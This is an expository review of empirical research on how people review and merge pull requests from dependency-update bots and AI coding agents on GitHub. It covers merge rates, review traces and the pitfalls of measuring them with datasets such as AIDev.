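# Human Review of Pull Requests Written by Bots and AI Agents: What the Empirical Studies Show

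## Pull requests, review, and the records researchers mine

A pull request is a proposed change to a code repository, opened on a hosting site such as GitHub. Other people check the change and comment on specific lines, a process called code review. Someone with the right permissions then either merges the change into the main code or closes the request without merging it. GitHub keeps the history of every public pull request, so researchers can study large numbers of reviews without observing the reviewers directly.

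Software now writes many pull requests. In Amplifying's *Agent Trends*, an index of public GitHub activity, 21% of sampled pull requests carried the mark of an AI coding agent as of 31 October 2026. In a June 2026 sample of 7,998 pull requests in Amplifying's *Coding Agents*, 17.4% carried such a mark, and dependency bots had opened another 13.8%.

A dependency bot, such as Dependabot or Renovate, follows fixed rules and opens a pull request to update an outside package when a new version is released. According to *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026), these bots usually work on a predictable schedule, change a narrow range of files and use template messages. A coding agent has much more latitude. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a large language model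 that runs in a loop towards a goal and has tools for acting on its surroundings. It can search the code, edit files, run the tests and try again, and its pull request may contain anything from a small bug fix to a whole feature. A code-review agent, such as CodeRabbit, comments on pull requests that people or other machines have opened. One product name can cover both kinds of agent. GitHub sells a coding agent and a code-review agent under the name Copilot, and Khosravani and Mockus found 34,940 commits by CodeRabbit between December 2025 and April 2026.

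### One pull request, from task to merge

Copilot's coding agent is the easiest to follow because it does most of its work in public. GitHub lists several ways for a developer to give it a task, including assigning it an issue (a written bug report or request on GitHub) or using a chat window, the command line or a phone. According to Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks*, the agent first adds an "eyes" emoji to an assigned issue. It then creates a branch, a separate line of work whose name begins with "copilot/", and opens a draft pull request linked to the issue. It pushes commits (saved sets of changes) as it works, then posts a "Copilot finished work" event and requests a review from the developer.

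The instruction given to the agent is often not recorded. When the task came as an issue, the issue text is the prompt and anyone can read it. Otherwise, as Robbes and colleagues point out, the repository usually holds only the agent's output and little evidence of how closely a developer supervised the work.

Continuous integration (CI) then automatically builds and tests the change, recording a pass or failure for each check. On Copilot's pull requests, these checks wait by default until a person clicks the "Approve and run workflows" button. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) explains that the wait is a security measure, because the checks may have access to passwords and tokens. Since March 2026, a repository's administrators have been able to turn it off. The click shows that a person was present, but not whether they read the code.

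Then people respond, or don't. Li, Zhang and Hassan (2026), in *AIDev*, follow one Copilot pull request in which a human reviewer gave feedback and the agent answered with a further commit and a written reply. Feedback can take the form of a general comment on the pull request or an inline comment attached to particular lines. A reviewer who submits a formal review also picks one of three verdicts, which GitHub defines as follows:

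- "Comment" leaves general feedback without approving or asking for changes.
- "Approve" signals that the change is ready to merge.
- "Request changes" flags feedback that the author should address before the merge.

Reviews appear in the data as "commented", "approved" or "changes requested". Anyone with read access can submit a review, so an approval in a public repository doesn't necessarily come from a maintainer. Administrators can require approvals before a merge. For Copilot's work, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, the approval of the person who requested the work doesn't count towards the required number, so somebody else has to approve.

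GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes a feature, announced in September 2026, that lets Copilot's reviewer submit an approval that counts towards a repository's approval requirement. The feature is off by default. Any count of approvals that runs past that date has to separate human approvals from Copilot's.

The last entry is the merge or closure, with an account name and a time. GitHub doesn't prompt for a reason when someone closes a pull request, so the record includes one only if a person chose to write it.

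Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, leaves much less of a public record. Robbes and colleagues describe its users as iterating privately on OpenAI's service before a pull request exists. The pull request links to a detailed session log, but outsiders can't open it. LogicStar's *Agents in the Wild*, a public tracker of agent activity, likewise notes that Copilot opens a draft without anyone's approval, while Codex creates a pull request only after a human has approved it. Because of this difference, even a simple statistic like the merge rate depends on whether drafts are counted. In October 2025, leaving them out raised Copilot's merge rate on another tracker, PRarena, from 63.2% to 93.1%.

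### What review is for

Finding defects is the obvious purpose of code review, but functional bugs are a minority of what reviewers find. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) summarises the older research. Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009) studied industrial and student reviews and found that most defects made the code harder to understand or change but did not affect the program's visible behaviour. Bacchelli and Bird (2013) found that reviews at Microsoft spread knowledge, kept teams aware of each other's work and brought up alternative solutions. They also found that reviewers' main difficulty was understanding the change.

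Review also keeps a change in line with the project's conventions, many of which are unwritten. Farrag gives an example from an agent's pull request to the Arize-ai/phoenix project. The agent had edited documentation about evaluating data, and a reviewer remarked that it was more common to use a different function, already defined in a file the agent hadn't touched. No test would have caught this, because the agent's version wasn't broken, and the reviewer had to know how people use the project to make the comment.

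The main evidence that skipping review does harm comes from McIntosh and colleagues (2014), who studied three open-source projects, Qt, VTK and ITK. Lower review coverage (the share of changes that were reviewed) was associated with more defects after release. Thongtanunam and colleagues (2016) found a strong association between having a larger share of reviewers without expertise in a module and more post-release defects in that module. These results give a decent reason to worry about unreviewed changes, but they are only associations. A neglected part of a project could have little review and many bugs for the same underlying reason. All the code in both studies was also written by people.

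Reviews of human work are often brief too. Farrag cites a comparison by Khelifi and colleagues (2026) in which the median pull request had no inline comments, whether an agent or a person wrote it. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found no review comments on 37.9% of human pull requests. The human pull requests in both studies are recent, so neither figure is strictly a pre-AI baseline. But Agarwal and colleagues also collected the same repositories' histories back to 2020 and saw no trend of interest before agents arrived, which suggests that reviews were already short. A lack of comments on an agent's pull request therefore doesn't by itself show that reviewers treated it unusually.

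### The trace and the inspection

Researchers can count the comments, verdicts and button presses recorded on GitHub, but they can't observe how carefully someone inspected the code. If a maintainer reads every line, runs the code locally, finds nothing wrong and merges without commenting, GitHub records a merge and no review. It records an approved review even when the maintainer only glanced at the title before approving. Agarwal and colleagues state that their measures may miss the depth of a review, the difficulty of the change, and any discussion that took place off the platform.

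This problem is worse for some agents than for others. A Codex user may have read the whole change in OpenAI's interface before creating the pull request, or may have created it without reading the change. If the user then merges it quickly without comment, the public record on GitHub is the same in both cases. Copilot's draft is already public while the agent works, so more of any checking may leave a public record. A low comment count is therefore weaker evidence of neglect for Codex than for Copilot.

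Whether a pull request received independent review also depends on who counts as a reviewer. The developer who assigned the task is a second reviewer if the agent is considered the author, but is checking their own work if the agent is considered a tool. Agarwal and colleagues show that this choice alone determines whether the rate of independent review for agent pull requests is above or below the human rate. GitHub's rule on required approvals follows the second, stricter reading. That seems right for measuring independent review, because the person who framed the task is likely to share its blind spots. However, it excludes the developer's reading of code they didn't write, which is still a check of some kind.

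### AIDev and "Agents in the Wild"

Most of the counts in this field come from AIDev, a public dataset that Li, Zhang and Hassan built at Queen's University in Canada. It holds 932,791 agent pull requests from 116,211 repositories, with a cutoff of 1 August 2025. The full set has only basic facts such as title, description, state and timestamps. A detailed subset of 33,596 pull requests, from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars (GitHub's bookmarks, a rough measure of popularity), adds comments, review verdicts, commits, changed lines and a timeline of events. The subset has only 4,923 links between pull requests and issues, so at least 85% of its pull requests have no linked issue that could show what the agent was asked to do. It also has no table devoted to CI results.

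AIDev identifies agents by the labels they leave. The dataset's first preprint, *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025), lists the search term for each agent. LogicStar's tracker uses similar rules, which are documented in its code repository. The table compares the two sets of rules and includes the full AIDev counts from Khosravani and Mockus and the subset counts from *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026).

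| Agent | How AIDev detects it | How "Agents in the Wild" detects it | All of AIDev | Detailed subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Branch name starts with "codex/" | Same | 814,522 | 21,799 |
| Copilot | Branch name starts with "copilot/", plus a check of the account name | Branch name only | 50,447 | 4,970 |
| Cursor | Branch name starts with "cursor/" | Same | 32,941 | 1,541 |
| Devin | Devin's own bot account opened it | Same | 29,744 | 4,827 |
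| Claude Code | The text "Co-Authored-By: Claude" | First commit by "claude", or branch name starts with "claude/" | 5,137 | 459 |

Codex accounts for 87% of the full dataset and 65% of the subset. Data collection for Codex began at its launch on 16 May 2025 and ended, as it did for the other agents, on 1 August. A pooled AIDev figure therefore mostly describes how people handled one product in its first eleven weeks, and that product's users may check its work where the dataset doesn't record it. Studies that break their results down by agent are much more useful than those that don't. Because so many papers share this one source, agreement among five of them is closer to one observation than to five.

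"Agents in the Wild" has broader coverage. LogicStar has tracked all public pull requests from people, bots and ten agents since 15 May 2025, and updates its database hourly. Agarwal and colleagues used the data through 12 November 2025 and kept repositories with at least ten stars and with both agent and human pull requests. They sampled 3,000 of these repositories, were able to retrieve 2,860, and collected each one's full pull-request history from January 2020 to February 2026, a total of more than 2.5 million pull requests. Their dataset is one of the few that can show change over time, but it doesn't represent GitHub in general because it excludes repositories without agent pull requests.

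Both datasets miss agents that leave no label. Developers often use an agent under their own account, so Ghaleb (2026), in *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub*, tries to identify the agent from other characteristics of the pull request. Some agents have a setting that turns their signature off, and Robbes and colleagues have seen project files that tell the agent never to sign its commits. "Agents in the Wild" counts every pull request that matches no known pattern as human. Some of its "human" pull requests therefore come from agents, and the measured differences between the two groups are probably smaller than the real ones.

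Khosravani and Mockus tried to measure how much a search of pull requests overlooks by searching commits instead. For the months AIDev covers, they found 7,102 repositories with Claude Code commits, where AIDev has 1,915 with Claude Code pull requests. By their calculation, a census of pull requests misses 79% of the adopters found through commits. The commit search, in turn, missed nearly all of AIDev's 84,704 Codex repositories, finding only 37. The 79% gap matters less for studies of review, because a commit that went straight into the main code never had a pull request to review. Still, some agent code enters projects by a route these datasets don't cover.

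### Why 2025 figures don't describe the agents of late 2026

AIDev's current release, from May 2026, added annotations but didn't update the agent pull requests, so a paper from autumn 2026 may still rest on data from summer 2025. The mix of agents has changed substantially since then. Claude Code supplies about 0.5 per cent of AIDev, partly because its workflow didn't include pull requests until 29 September 2025, as Robbes and colleagues note. In Amplifying's June 2026 sample, Claude Code accounted for about three quarters of the pull requests with an agent mark, and by late October it was producing roughly five times as many as Codex.

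The tools also work differently now. Four days after AIDev's cutoff, Copilot stopped acting on comments unless someone with write access mentioned it by name, according to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent* (2025). Before that, a comment meant for a colleague could trigger the agent, which may have affected what people were willing to write. The optional CI wait and the machine approvals came later. The underlying models have also improved. Robbes and colleagues cite an estimate that the length of task a model can complete alone doubles every seven months. At that pace, an agent in December 2026 could handle tasks about five times as long as one in July 2025, and longer tasks usually mean bigger changes to read.

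Reviewers have changed their behaviour too. In the repositories that Agarwal and colleagues followed, the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12% in February 2026, slightly below the rate of about 14% for human pull requests. A study with data ending in August 2025 would have included only the start of that decline.

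## Counts from dependency-update bots

Dependency bots have opened pull requests since at least 2017, and researchers have counted the outcomes for almost as long. A typical pull request from one of these bots raises a version number in the file that lists a project's outside packages. The maintainer mainly needs to know whether the project still works with the new version. Merge rates are a poor measure of human checking even for these pull requests, where they should work best.

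### How Dependabot works

GitHub bought Dependabot in 2019 and released a built-in version in June 2020. *Automating Dependency Updates in Practice* (He, He and colleagues, 2022) describes its two services, version updates and security updates. Version updates start when a project adds a configuration file called dependabot.yml. The bot then checks for new releases daily, weekly or monthly and, by default, opens a separate pull request for each outdated package. The file can also limit updates to certain packages or exclude some. Security updates don't need the file. GitHub scans repositories for packages with known vulnerabilities and alerts the owner, who can have Dependabot open a pull request that moves the project to a patched version.

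According to GitHub's documentation, Dependabot by default keeps at most five version-update pull requests open at a time and opens more as maintainers merge those. The total number it opens therefore depends partly on how fast people deal with them. A newer option combines several updates into one pull request.

Dependabot's pull requests also carry a compatibility score, the percentage of CI runs across GitHub that passed when projects made the same version update. He and colleagues found a known score on only 3.4% of pull requests. Projects merged 30% of the updates that scored below 80%, and 80% of those with a perfect score. Maintainers may have followed the score, or the low-scoring updates may also have failed the projects' own tests.

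Merging can also be automatic. GitHub declined to build automatic merging into Dependabot, arguing that malicious releases could then spread without maintainers' supervision. Projects used separate apps and CI workflows instead, and these merged 8.17% of the pull requests that He and colleagues studied. GitHub also has a general auto-merge setting, which merges a pull request once the required checks have passed and the required approvals have been given. Figures in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) imply that about 14% of 1,462 popular repositories used this setting on at least one Dependabot pull request between July 2025 and April 2026. That is a lower bound on automatic merging because it excludes the separate apps and workflows.

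### Merge rates from 2017 to 2022

*Can Automated Pull Requests Encourage Software Developers to Upgrade Out-of-Date Dependencies?* (Mirhosseini and Parnin, 2017) compared 7,470 JavaScript projects: 2,578 that had received pull requests from Greenkeeper, an early bot, 3,619 that displayed a badge that turned red when packages were out of date, and 1,273 that used neither. The Greenkeeper projects upgraded their packages 1.6 times as often as the projects with neither, and the badge projects 1.4 times as often.

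Projects chose whether to use these tools, so the bot may not explain the whole difference between the groups. The Greenkeeper group averaged about twice as many stars as the group with no tool. A Dependabot study by He and colleagues has a similar problem. In its 613 projects, packages were an average of 49 days behind their latest releases at adoption and 25 days behind three months later, but the average had already fallen from 74 days to 49 in the three months before adoption.

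Maintainers merged only 32% of Greenkeeper's pull requests. Having CI made little difference to the merge rate, which was 26% without it and 32% with it. Maintainers had some reason to be wary, since 24% of builds failed after a version change, and Mirhosseini and Parnin found several merged updates that projects reversed after two or three days.

*On the Use of Dependabot Security Pull Requests* (Alfadel, Costa and colleagues, 2021) covers security updates in 2,904 JavaScript projects between June 2017 and April 2020. Projects had merged 65.4% of the 13,003 pull requests that were no longer open, with a median time to merge of one day. Including the open ones would lower the rate to about 56%. Speed of merging was strongly associated with previous experience with Dependabot's security updates, but not with the severity of the vulnerability or the risk of a breaking change. This suggests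 that speed depended more on whether a project had a routine for these updates than on a judgement about each one.

The largest count comes from He and colleagues, who followed Dependabot in 1,823 projects up to February 2022. Projects merged 70.1% of 502,752 ordinary version updates. They merged 73.7% of security updates when the project had a configuration file and 76.0% when it didn't. These rates are defined as the proportion merged, so they appear to include open pull requests in the denominator. The median time to merge an ordinary update was about four hours (0.18 days). Security updates took longer on average, even though most surveyed developers said they prioritized them. One reason may be that some vulnerabilities affect only development tools, which never run in the finished product.

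The rise from 32% to 70% may partly reflect growing trust in bots, but the studies also selected projects differently. Mirhosseini and Parnin included projects that had received a single Greenkeeper pull request. He and colleagues required at least ten merged Dependabot pull requests and regular activity over the past year, which removed most of the projects that had ignored the bot.

In the same data, the median time to the first recorded human action on these updates was 0.17 days, almost the same as the median time to merge. The simplest explanation is that people's first action was usually to merge, though the two medians cover different sets of pull requests.

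### Updates that the bot closes

Suppose versions 2.1, 2.2 and 2.3 of a package come out within a month, and a maintainer looks at updates once a month. Dependabot opens a pull request for each version and closes the previous pull request as superseded. The maintainer merges the last one. The project is now up to date and nobody has rejected an update, but the merge rate is one in three. A maintainer who looked every day could have merged all three.

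This happens constantly in practice. One of the researchers in Alfadel and colleagues' study read 4,440 security updates that had closed without a merge and sorted them by reason:

| Reason for closing | Share of unmerged updates |
|---|---|
| A newer update replaced it | 50.8% |
| The project had already made the update | 30.1% |
| The project no longer used the package | 6.6% |
| Another package's requirements blocked it | 6.4% |
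| Tests failed | 3.2% |
| Error in the bot's update | 1.4% |
| Did not meet the project's standards for pull requests | 1.1% |
| Unknown | 0.4% |

Dependabot itself closed about 94% of the pull requests that were closed without being merged. People closed fewer than 6%, or roughly 260, and merged 8,506. He et al. found the same pattern in a much smaller check, where the bot had closed nine of the ten closed pull requests that had some earlier human activity.

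So a merge rate of 65% does not mean that maintainers rejected the other 35% of updates. Some projects had already made the update by hand, and counting those cases as acceptances would raise the rate to about 76%. Superseded updates are harder to classify because the maintainer neither merged nor refused the change before the next release. The record doesn't show whether they planned to merge it or had stopped reading Dependabot's messages.

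### Notification fatigue

Some maintainers start ignoring all of a bot's pull requests because it opens so many. Researchers call this notification fatigue. A related problem is update suspicion, where one update that breaks the code makes a developer reluctant to merge later ones. He et al. take both terms from Mirhosseini and Parnin's work on Greenkeeper.

Studies of other bots reached similar conclusions. According to Tanaka and colleagues, Wessel and colleagues (2021) identified interruptions and noise as a central challenge for maintainers who use bots. Rombaut and colleagues (2023) studied the issues that Greenkeeper opened when a new release within a project's accepted version range broke the build. The issues created a lot of maintenance work, and according to He and colleagues, many were false alarms caused by faults in the project's own CI.

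The median project in He and colleagues' sample had received 204 pull requests from Dependabot. Maintainers often configured the bot to send fewer. About 43% of projects changed at least one setting that controls how much it sends, and 336 projects made it check for updates less often. When projects changed the limit on open pull requests more than 90 days after adopting Dependabot, they lowered it nearly two thirds of the time. In all, 206 projects dropped Dependabot's version updates, but only 27 gave a reason. The most common was notification fatigue, which nine mentioned, while seven complained that the bot could not group related updates.

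Fatigue was far from universal, however. In the accompanying survey of 131 developers, 31% agreed that Dependabot often opened more pull requests than they could handle, and 47% disagreed. One respondent pointed out that projects with few dependencies get much less noise.

### Two bots in one community

Two studies of scientific software compare bots with people in the same communities. *Understanding Maintenance and Support in a Community-Driven Scientific Workflow Ecosystem* (Alam, Roy and colleagues, 2026) covers 49,770 pull requests from Galaxy, a web platform for scientific data analysis. The same team's *Maintenance and Support in Community-Driven Scientific Pipeline Ecosystems* (2026) covers 35,411 pull requests from nf-core, a shared collection of analysis pipelines. The data run to 31 March 2026 for Galaxy and 8 April 2026 for nf-core, and the denominators include open pull requests.

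| Opened by | Galaxy: merged | Galaxy: median time to merge | nf-core: merged | nf-core: median time to merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 88.7% | 0.29 days | 96.9% | 0.39 days |
| Dependabot | 68.6% | 0.33 days | 72.1% | 0.54 days |
| Renovate | no separate figure | no separate figure | 98.5% | 0.43 days |
| Other bots | 63.7% | 0.35 days | 51.9% | 4.95 days |

Dependabot's merge rate in both communities is close to the 2022 figure of 70%. In nf-core, Renovate does much the same job, but its merge rate is 26 percentage points higher than Dependabot's and slightly higher than that of people. It is therefore not safe to generalise that bots get rejected more often than humans, even within one community.

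Alam and colleagues suggest that Renovate's updates fit well with nf-core's review process, but this mostly restates the result. The counts don't show which of several plausible causes is responsible. Most of the gap consists of closures. Among pull requests that had reached a decision, 22.8% of Dependabot's closed without a merge, compared with 1.6% of Renovate's. Superseded updates are an obvious possible cause, given how many security updates Dependabot closed in the earlier study. A bot that updated an existing pull request to the newer version, instead of opening a replacement, would avoid those closures even if no one reviewed more carefully.

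Grouping updates could have a similar effect. Some packages only work if a project updates them together. If a bot proposes them one at a time, each pull request may fail its tests, and the maintainer may update all the packages by hand and let the bot close its pull requests. A single grouped pull request could pass the tests and count as a merge. As of March 2023, Renovate offered both grouping and automatic merging, while Dependabot offered neither.

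Automatic merging also raises the rate. In nf-core, 99.5% of the pull requests with GitHub's auto-merge setting switched on were merged, but this is weak evidence of cause because people tend to switch the setting on when they already want the change. A regression that controlled for this setting and for the repository still found much higher odds of merging for Renovate's pull requests in nf-core than for Dependabot's, so the gap is less likely to come only from the two bots working in different repositories. But the setting doesn't capture merges by separate workflows, so automatic merging could explain more of the gap than the regression suggests.

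The choice of bot may reflect how a project works. Of the 206 projects that dropped Dependabot in He and colleagues' sample, 122 moved to Renovate. People who take the trouble to switch bots and configure the new one probably also pay more attention to its pull requests. We can't reliably divide the 26 points among these explanations without each repository's configuration and a record of who closed each pull request.

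### When passing tests decide

Many projects rely mainly on their test suite to check an update, and someone merges it if the tests pass. In a survey by He and colleagues, 85% of developers agreed that they respond fast to a Dependabot pull request if it can be safely merged. One wrote, "I almost never have to look at Dependabot PRs because I have tests".

Automatic merging removes the last manual step, clicking to merge. Another respondent, who wanted the feature, described it as "something that basically already happens when I merge such PRs". A merge under a person's name may therefore involve no more inspection than one made by an automated workflow. The human judgement came earlier, when somebody wrote the tests and decided that passing them was enough.

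Relying on a project's existing tests to check a version update can be reasonable, because the question is mostly whether the project still behaves as before. It depends on the tests being good, and several respondents said that Dependabot works well only in projects with a strong test suite. Earlier research cited by He and colleagues found that test suites are often unreliable at detecting incompatible updates. Some developers preferred to make the decision themselves, so they used Dependabot only to learn about new releases and then made the updates by hand. The bot's pull requests then counted as unmerged even when the information in them had been useful.

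Tests are a much weaker defence against a malicious release, because it can leave the project's normal behaviour intact. On 31 March 2026, attackers used a compromised account to publish versions of the popular package axios that brought in a remote access trojan, a program that gives an outsider control of a computer. A quick look at the pull request wouldn't help much either, because an ordinary update shows little more than a changed version number.

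Since July 2025, Dependabot has offered a cooldown setting that makes it wait a set number of days after a release before proposing it, so that other users and security tools have time to find problems. Tanaka and colleagues found that 135 of the same 1,462 popular repositories had adopted the setting by the end of April 2026. Of the 92 adoptions with a known motive, 83 involved security, and warnings from automated security checkers had prompted 43 of those. Seven days was by far the most common delay. GitHub later made a three-day cooldown the default for version updates, but security updates still arrive immediately.

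Cooldowns will also affect future merge rates. If a package's maintainers release a faulty version on Monday and a fix on Wednesday, a bot that waits may never propose the faulty version. That means one fewer superseded pull request, which raises the merge rate even though people review the same way as before.

### What carries over to coding agents

Some of these lessons apply directly to pull requests from coding agents. Anyone calculating a rejection rate should find out who closed each pull request and whether the change reached the code by another route. A short time to merge is weak evidence of careful reading. When machine-written pull requests pile up, some maintainers will limit how many they receive. They have less control over agents, because although a project can limit its own Dependabot to one open pull request at a time, any outside contributor can send it an agent's work.

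Tests are a weaker basis for accepting an agent's pull request than for accepting a dependency update. An agent's pull request may add a feature, and the project's existing tests can show that old features still work but usually not that the new one does what people wanted. If the agent also wrote the new tests, a misunderstanding of the task can end up in both the code and the tests. Someone still has to decide whether the change was worth making and whether it belongs in the project.

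Waiting for other users to find problems doesn't work for an agent's pull request either. Compatibility scores and cooldowns rely on other projects installing the same release, which thousands may do. An agent's new code usually exists in only one repository before it is merged, so leaving the pull request open for a week won't reveal anything unless somebody runs or reads the code. For these reasons, a coding agent's 70% merge rate would not mean the same thing as Dependabot's 70%.

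The records also differ in how often they include a reason for closing a pull request. Alfadel and colleagues excluded the roughly 1% of unmerged updates that had no comments and found a reason for nearly all the others, largely because Dependabot posts the reason when it closes a pull request. When a person closes an agent's pull request, the reason is often missing.

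## Counts of merge rates and times for coding agents

Projects merge most of the pull requests that coding agents open. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (Nachuma and Zibran, 2026) covers the 33,596 pull requests in AIDev's detailed subset, which date from 24 December 2024 to 30 July 2025. Projects had merged 71.5% of them, closed 21.6% without merging and left 6.9% open. The merge rate was 82.6% for Codex, 53.8% for Devin and 43.0% for Copilot.

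Decision times differed even more. The median time from opening to merge or closure was under an hour for Codex, 9 hours for Devin and 13 hours for Copilot. The means were about 19 hours for Codex and more than 80 for the other two, because some pull requests stay open for a very long time.

The counts don't show that Codex wrote the best code or that its reviewers were the least strict, mainly because of which pull requests the counts include.

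### Open cases and the weight of Codex

The merge rate depends first on whether open pull requests are counted. Leaving them out raises the pooled rate from 71.5% to 71.5 / (71.5 + 21.6) = 76.8%. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) also leaves them out and reports merge rates of 76.8% for agent pull requests and 82.8% for human ones. Neither method is wrong, but leaving out open pull requests assumes that projects will eventually merge them at the same rate as the rest. If projects merged all of them, the final rate would be 78.4%, and if they merged none, it would stay at 71.5%.

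The cutoff makes this worse. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, points out that the last merge or closure in the subset came less than four hours after the last pull request was opened. A pull request from the final day therefore counts as merged only if somebody merged it within hours. Russo collected the human pull requests in June 2026. They came from the same months as the agents' but had had almost a year longer to be merged or closed. To make the two groups comparable, Russo had to treat 8.1% of the resolved human pull requests as still open. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) uses a simpler rule. It counts a pull request as merged only if the merge came within eight weeks of submission, so old and new pull requests get the same amount of time.

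The mix of agents matters more. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) reports 24,014 merged pull requests in the subset. About 18,000 of them came from Codex, which had a merge rate of 82.6%. The other four agents together had a merge rate of 51%. Weighting all five agents equally gives 61%, using the 59.0% that *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (2026) reports for Claude Code and about 65% for Cursor, calculated by subtraction. In late October 2026, Claude Code was producing roughly five pull requests for every one from Codex. Combining the two agents' 2025 merge rates in that ratio gives 63%. So the pooled rate could fall by several points even if the agents' work and how people review it stayed the same.

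### The same agents after filtering

In *Comparing AI Coding Agents*, Pinna, Gong and colleagues (2026) kept only closed pull requests from projects with permissive licences. To select pull requests that somebody had evaluated, they also required at least one review or comment from someone other than the creator. This left 7,156 pull requests, including 44% of Copilot's but only 9% of Codex's. Codex's lead over Copilot in merge rate shrank from 40 percentage points to 10.

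Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, adjusted agents' merge rates for differences between repositories. They studied 9,428 closed agent pull requests from 489 Python repositories, with data to 20 November 2025. If one repository merges nearly everything and supplies half of an agent's pull requests, the agent's raw merge rate mostly reflects that repository's practices. Their model therefore gives each repository its own baseline and estimates how often an average repository would merge each agent's work.

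| Agent | All, including open | Closed, with feedback from others | Python, closed | Python, adjusted for repository |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 82.6% | 77.9% | 90.0% | 73.5% |
| Cursor | about 65% | 74.5% | 53.8% | 63.9% |
| Claude Code | 59.0% | 71.9% | 75.8% | 84.3% |
| Devin | 53.8% | 61.6% | 37.8% | 43.0% |
| Copilot | 43.0% | 68.0% | 69.4% | 59.6% |

The adjustment puts Claude Code ahead of Codex, but this order isn't reliable either, because the difference is not statistically significant and Claude Code contributed only 219 pull requests. Still, the adjustment lowered Codex's rate by more than 16 points, which suggests that its raw rate was high largely because of where people used it.

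### Attempts that never become pull requests

Copilot opens a draft pull request as soon as it gets a task, while Codex creates one only after a user approves it. Claude Code is closer to Codex. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an example in which a developer asks for a refactoring at the command line, and Claude Code edits the files before generating a pull request. The developer can drop a poor attempt before the pull request is created.

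Merge rates can differ widely just because users screen one agent's work before opening pull requests and don't screen another's. Suppose two agents each make 100 attempts, and 60 of each agent's attempts are good enough to merge. The first agent's users privately discard 30 of the 40 bad ones. They open 70 pull requests, and projects merge 60 of them, or 86%. The second agent opens a pull request for every attempt, so its merge rate is 60%. The rates differ by 26 points even though the agents are equally good and the reviewers apply the same standard.

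Nobody knows how many attempts Codex users discarded in 2025, so we can't correct the published rates for those attempts or say how much human checking the private step involved.

Decision times have the same problem. *Who Approved This?* (2026) notes that a pull request may be open before it is ready for review, so the time to merge can include the time spent writing the code. It normally does for Copilot, but for Codex the measured time starts after the code is finished.

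### Claude Code users compared with themselves

Comparing an agent's pull requests with ones the same people wrote themselves removes some of these differences. Watanabe and colleagues searched for pull requests containing the phrase "Generated with Claude Code" from the tool's release on 24 February 2025 to 30 April 2025. They excluded those still open and kept 567 from 157 projects, each matched with a human-written pull request by the same author in the same project.

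Projects merged 83.8% of the Claude Code pull requests and 91.0% of the human ones. The median time to merge was 1.23 hours for Claude Code and 1.04 hours for humans, a difference that was not statistically significant. Of the merged pull requests, 54.9% of Claude Code's and 58.5% of the humans' contained only one commit, which the researchers took to mean that nobody had revised them. Of the revised Claude Code pull requests, 47.7% needed bug fixes and 29.0% needed documentation changes. The developer who opened the pull request, rather than a separate reviewer, may have found these problems.

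The two groups of pull requests differed in the work they contained. Refactoring appeared in 24.9% of the merged Claude Code pull requests that the researchers classified and in 14.9% of the human ones. For tests, the shares were 18.8% and 4.5%. The researchers also dropped 176 Claude Code pull requests because the same author had too few human ones to match, which probably removed many newcomers. This and the exclusion of open pull requests may help explain why the 83.8% merge rate is so far above the 59.0% for Claude Code in AIDev. At least five of the 92 rejected pull requests were never meant to be merged, because their authors had opened them only to run automated checks.

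In the broader dataset of Agarwal and colleagues, agent pull requests had a shorter median time to merge than human ones in every month of the period. That difference disappeared, at least for early users of Claude Code, when the author and project were held constant. Agent pull requests may therefore merge faster more because of who uses agents, and in which projects, than because of how people respond to agent code.

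### Task type and size of change

Routine changes get merged more often than other changes. In Pinna and colleagues' filtered sample, the merge rate was 84.0% for routine maintenance and 82.1% for documentation, compared with 66.1% for new features, 66.0% for bug fixes and 55.4% for performance improvements. They call task type a dominant factor and warn that an agent that does a lot of documentation work may look better than it is.

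Task mix doesn't explain the gap between Codex and Copilot, however. Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran (2026), in *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects*, break down the whole AIDev subset by agent and task, with open pull requests in the denominator:

| Task | Codex | Cursor | Claude Code | Devin | Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 92% | 74% | 75% | 71% | 61% |
| New feature | 81% | 60% | 57% | 54% | 38% |
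| Bug fix | 82% | 68% | 57% | 43% | 42% |
| Refactoring | 80% | 65% | 50% | 57% | 48% |
| Tests | 84% | 62% | 50% | 50% | 37% |
| Performance | 68% | 46% | 67% | 35% | 27% |

The Claude Code figures for performance and tests are based on three and six pull requests, respectively. Bug fixes made up 40% of Copilot's pull requests and 20% of Codex's. But if Copilot had had Codex's mix of tasks and kept its own merge rate for each, its overall merge rate would still have been about 43%. The difference between the two agents' merge rates arises within every kind of task, as it would if changes were selected before pull requests were opened.

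The relationship between size and merging is less clear. Nachuma and Zibran found that larger changes had lower odds of being merged after adjusting for the agent. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* found no significant association between merging and the number of files or directories, but each additional commit was associated with about 5% lower odds of merging.

The number of commits is an imperfect measure of a pull request's size because commits accumulate while it is open. Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, found that an extra commit was associated with roughly double the odds of merging for Copilot but about 7% lower odds for Devin. Copilot pushes commits to an open draft as it works, so a Copilot pull request with few commits may be unfinished. Large changes may be harder to review, but they also likely come from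 harder tasks, and none of these associations can separate the two explanations.

### Merges within minutes

Russo found that 57.7% of merged agent pull requests were merged within six minutes of opening. The share was 80% among those with no recorded review or comment. Those with a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours to merge. A single median for all agent pull requests therefore describes neither group well.

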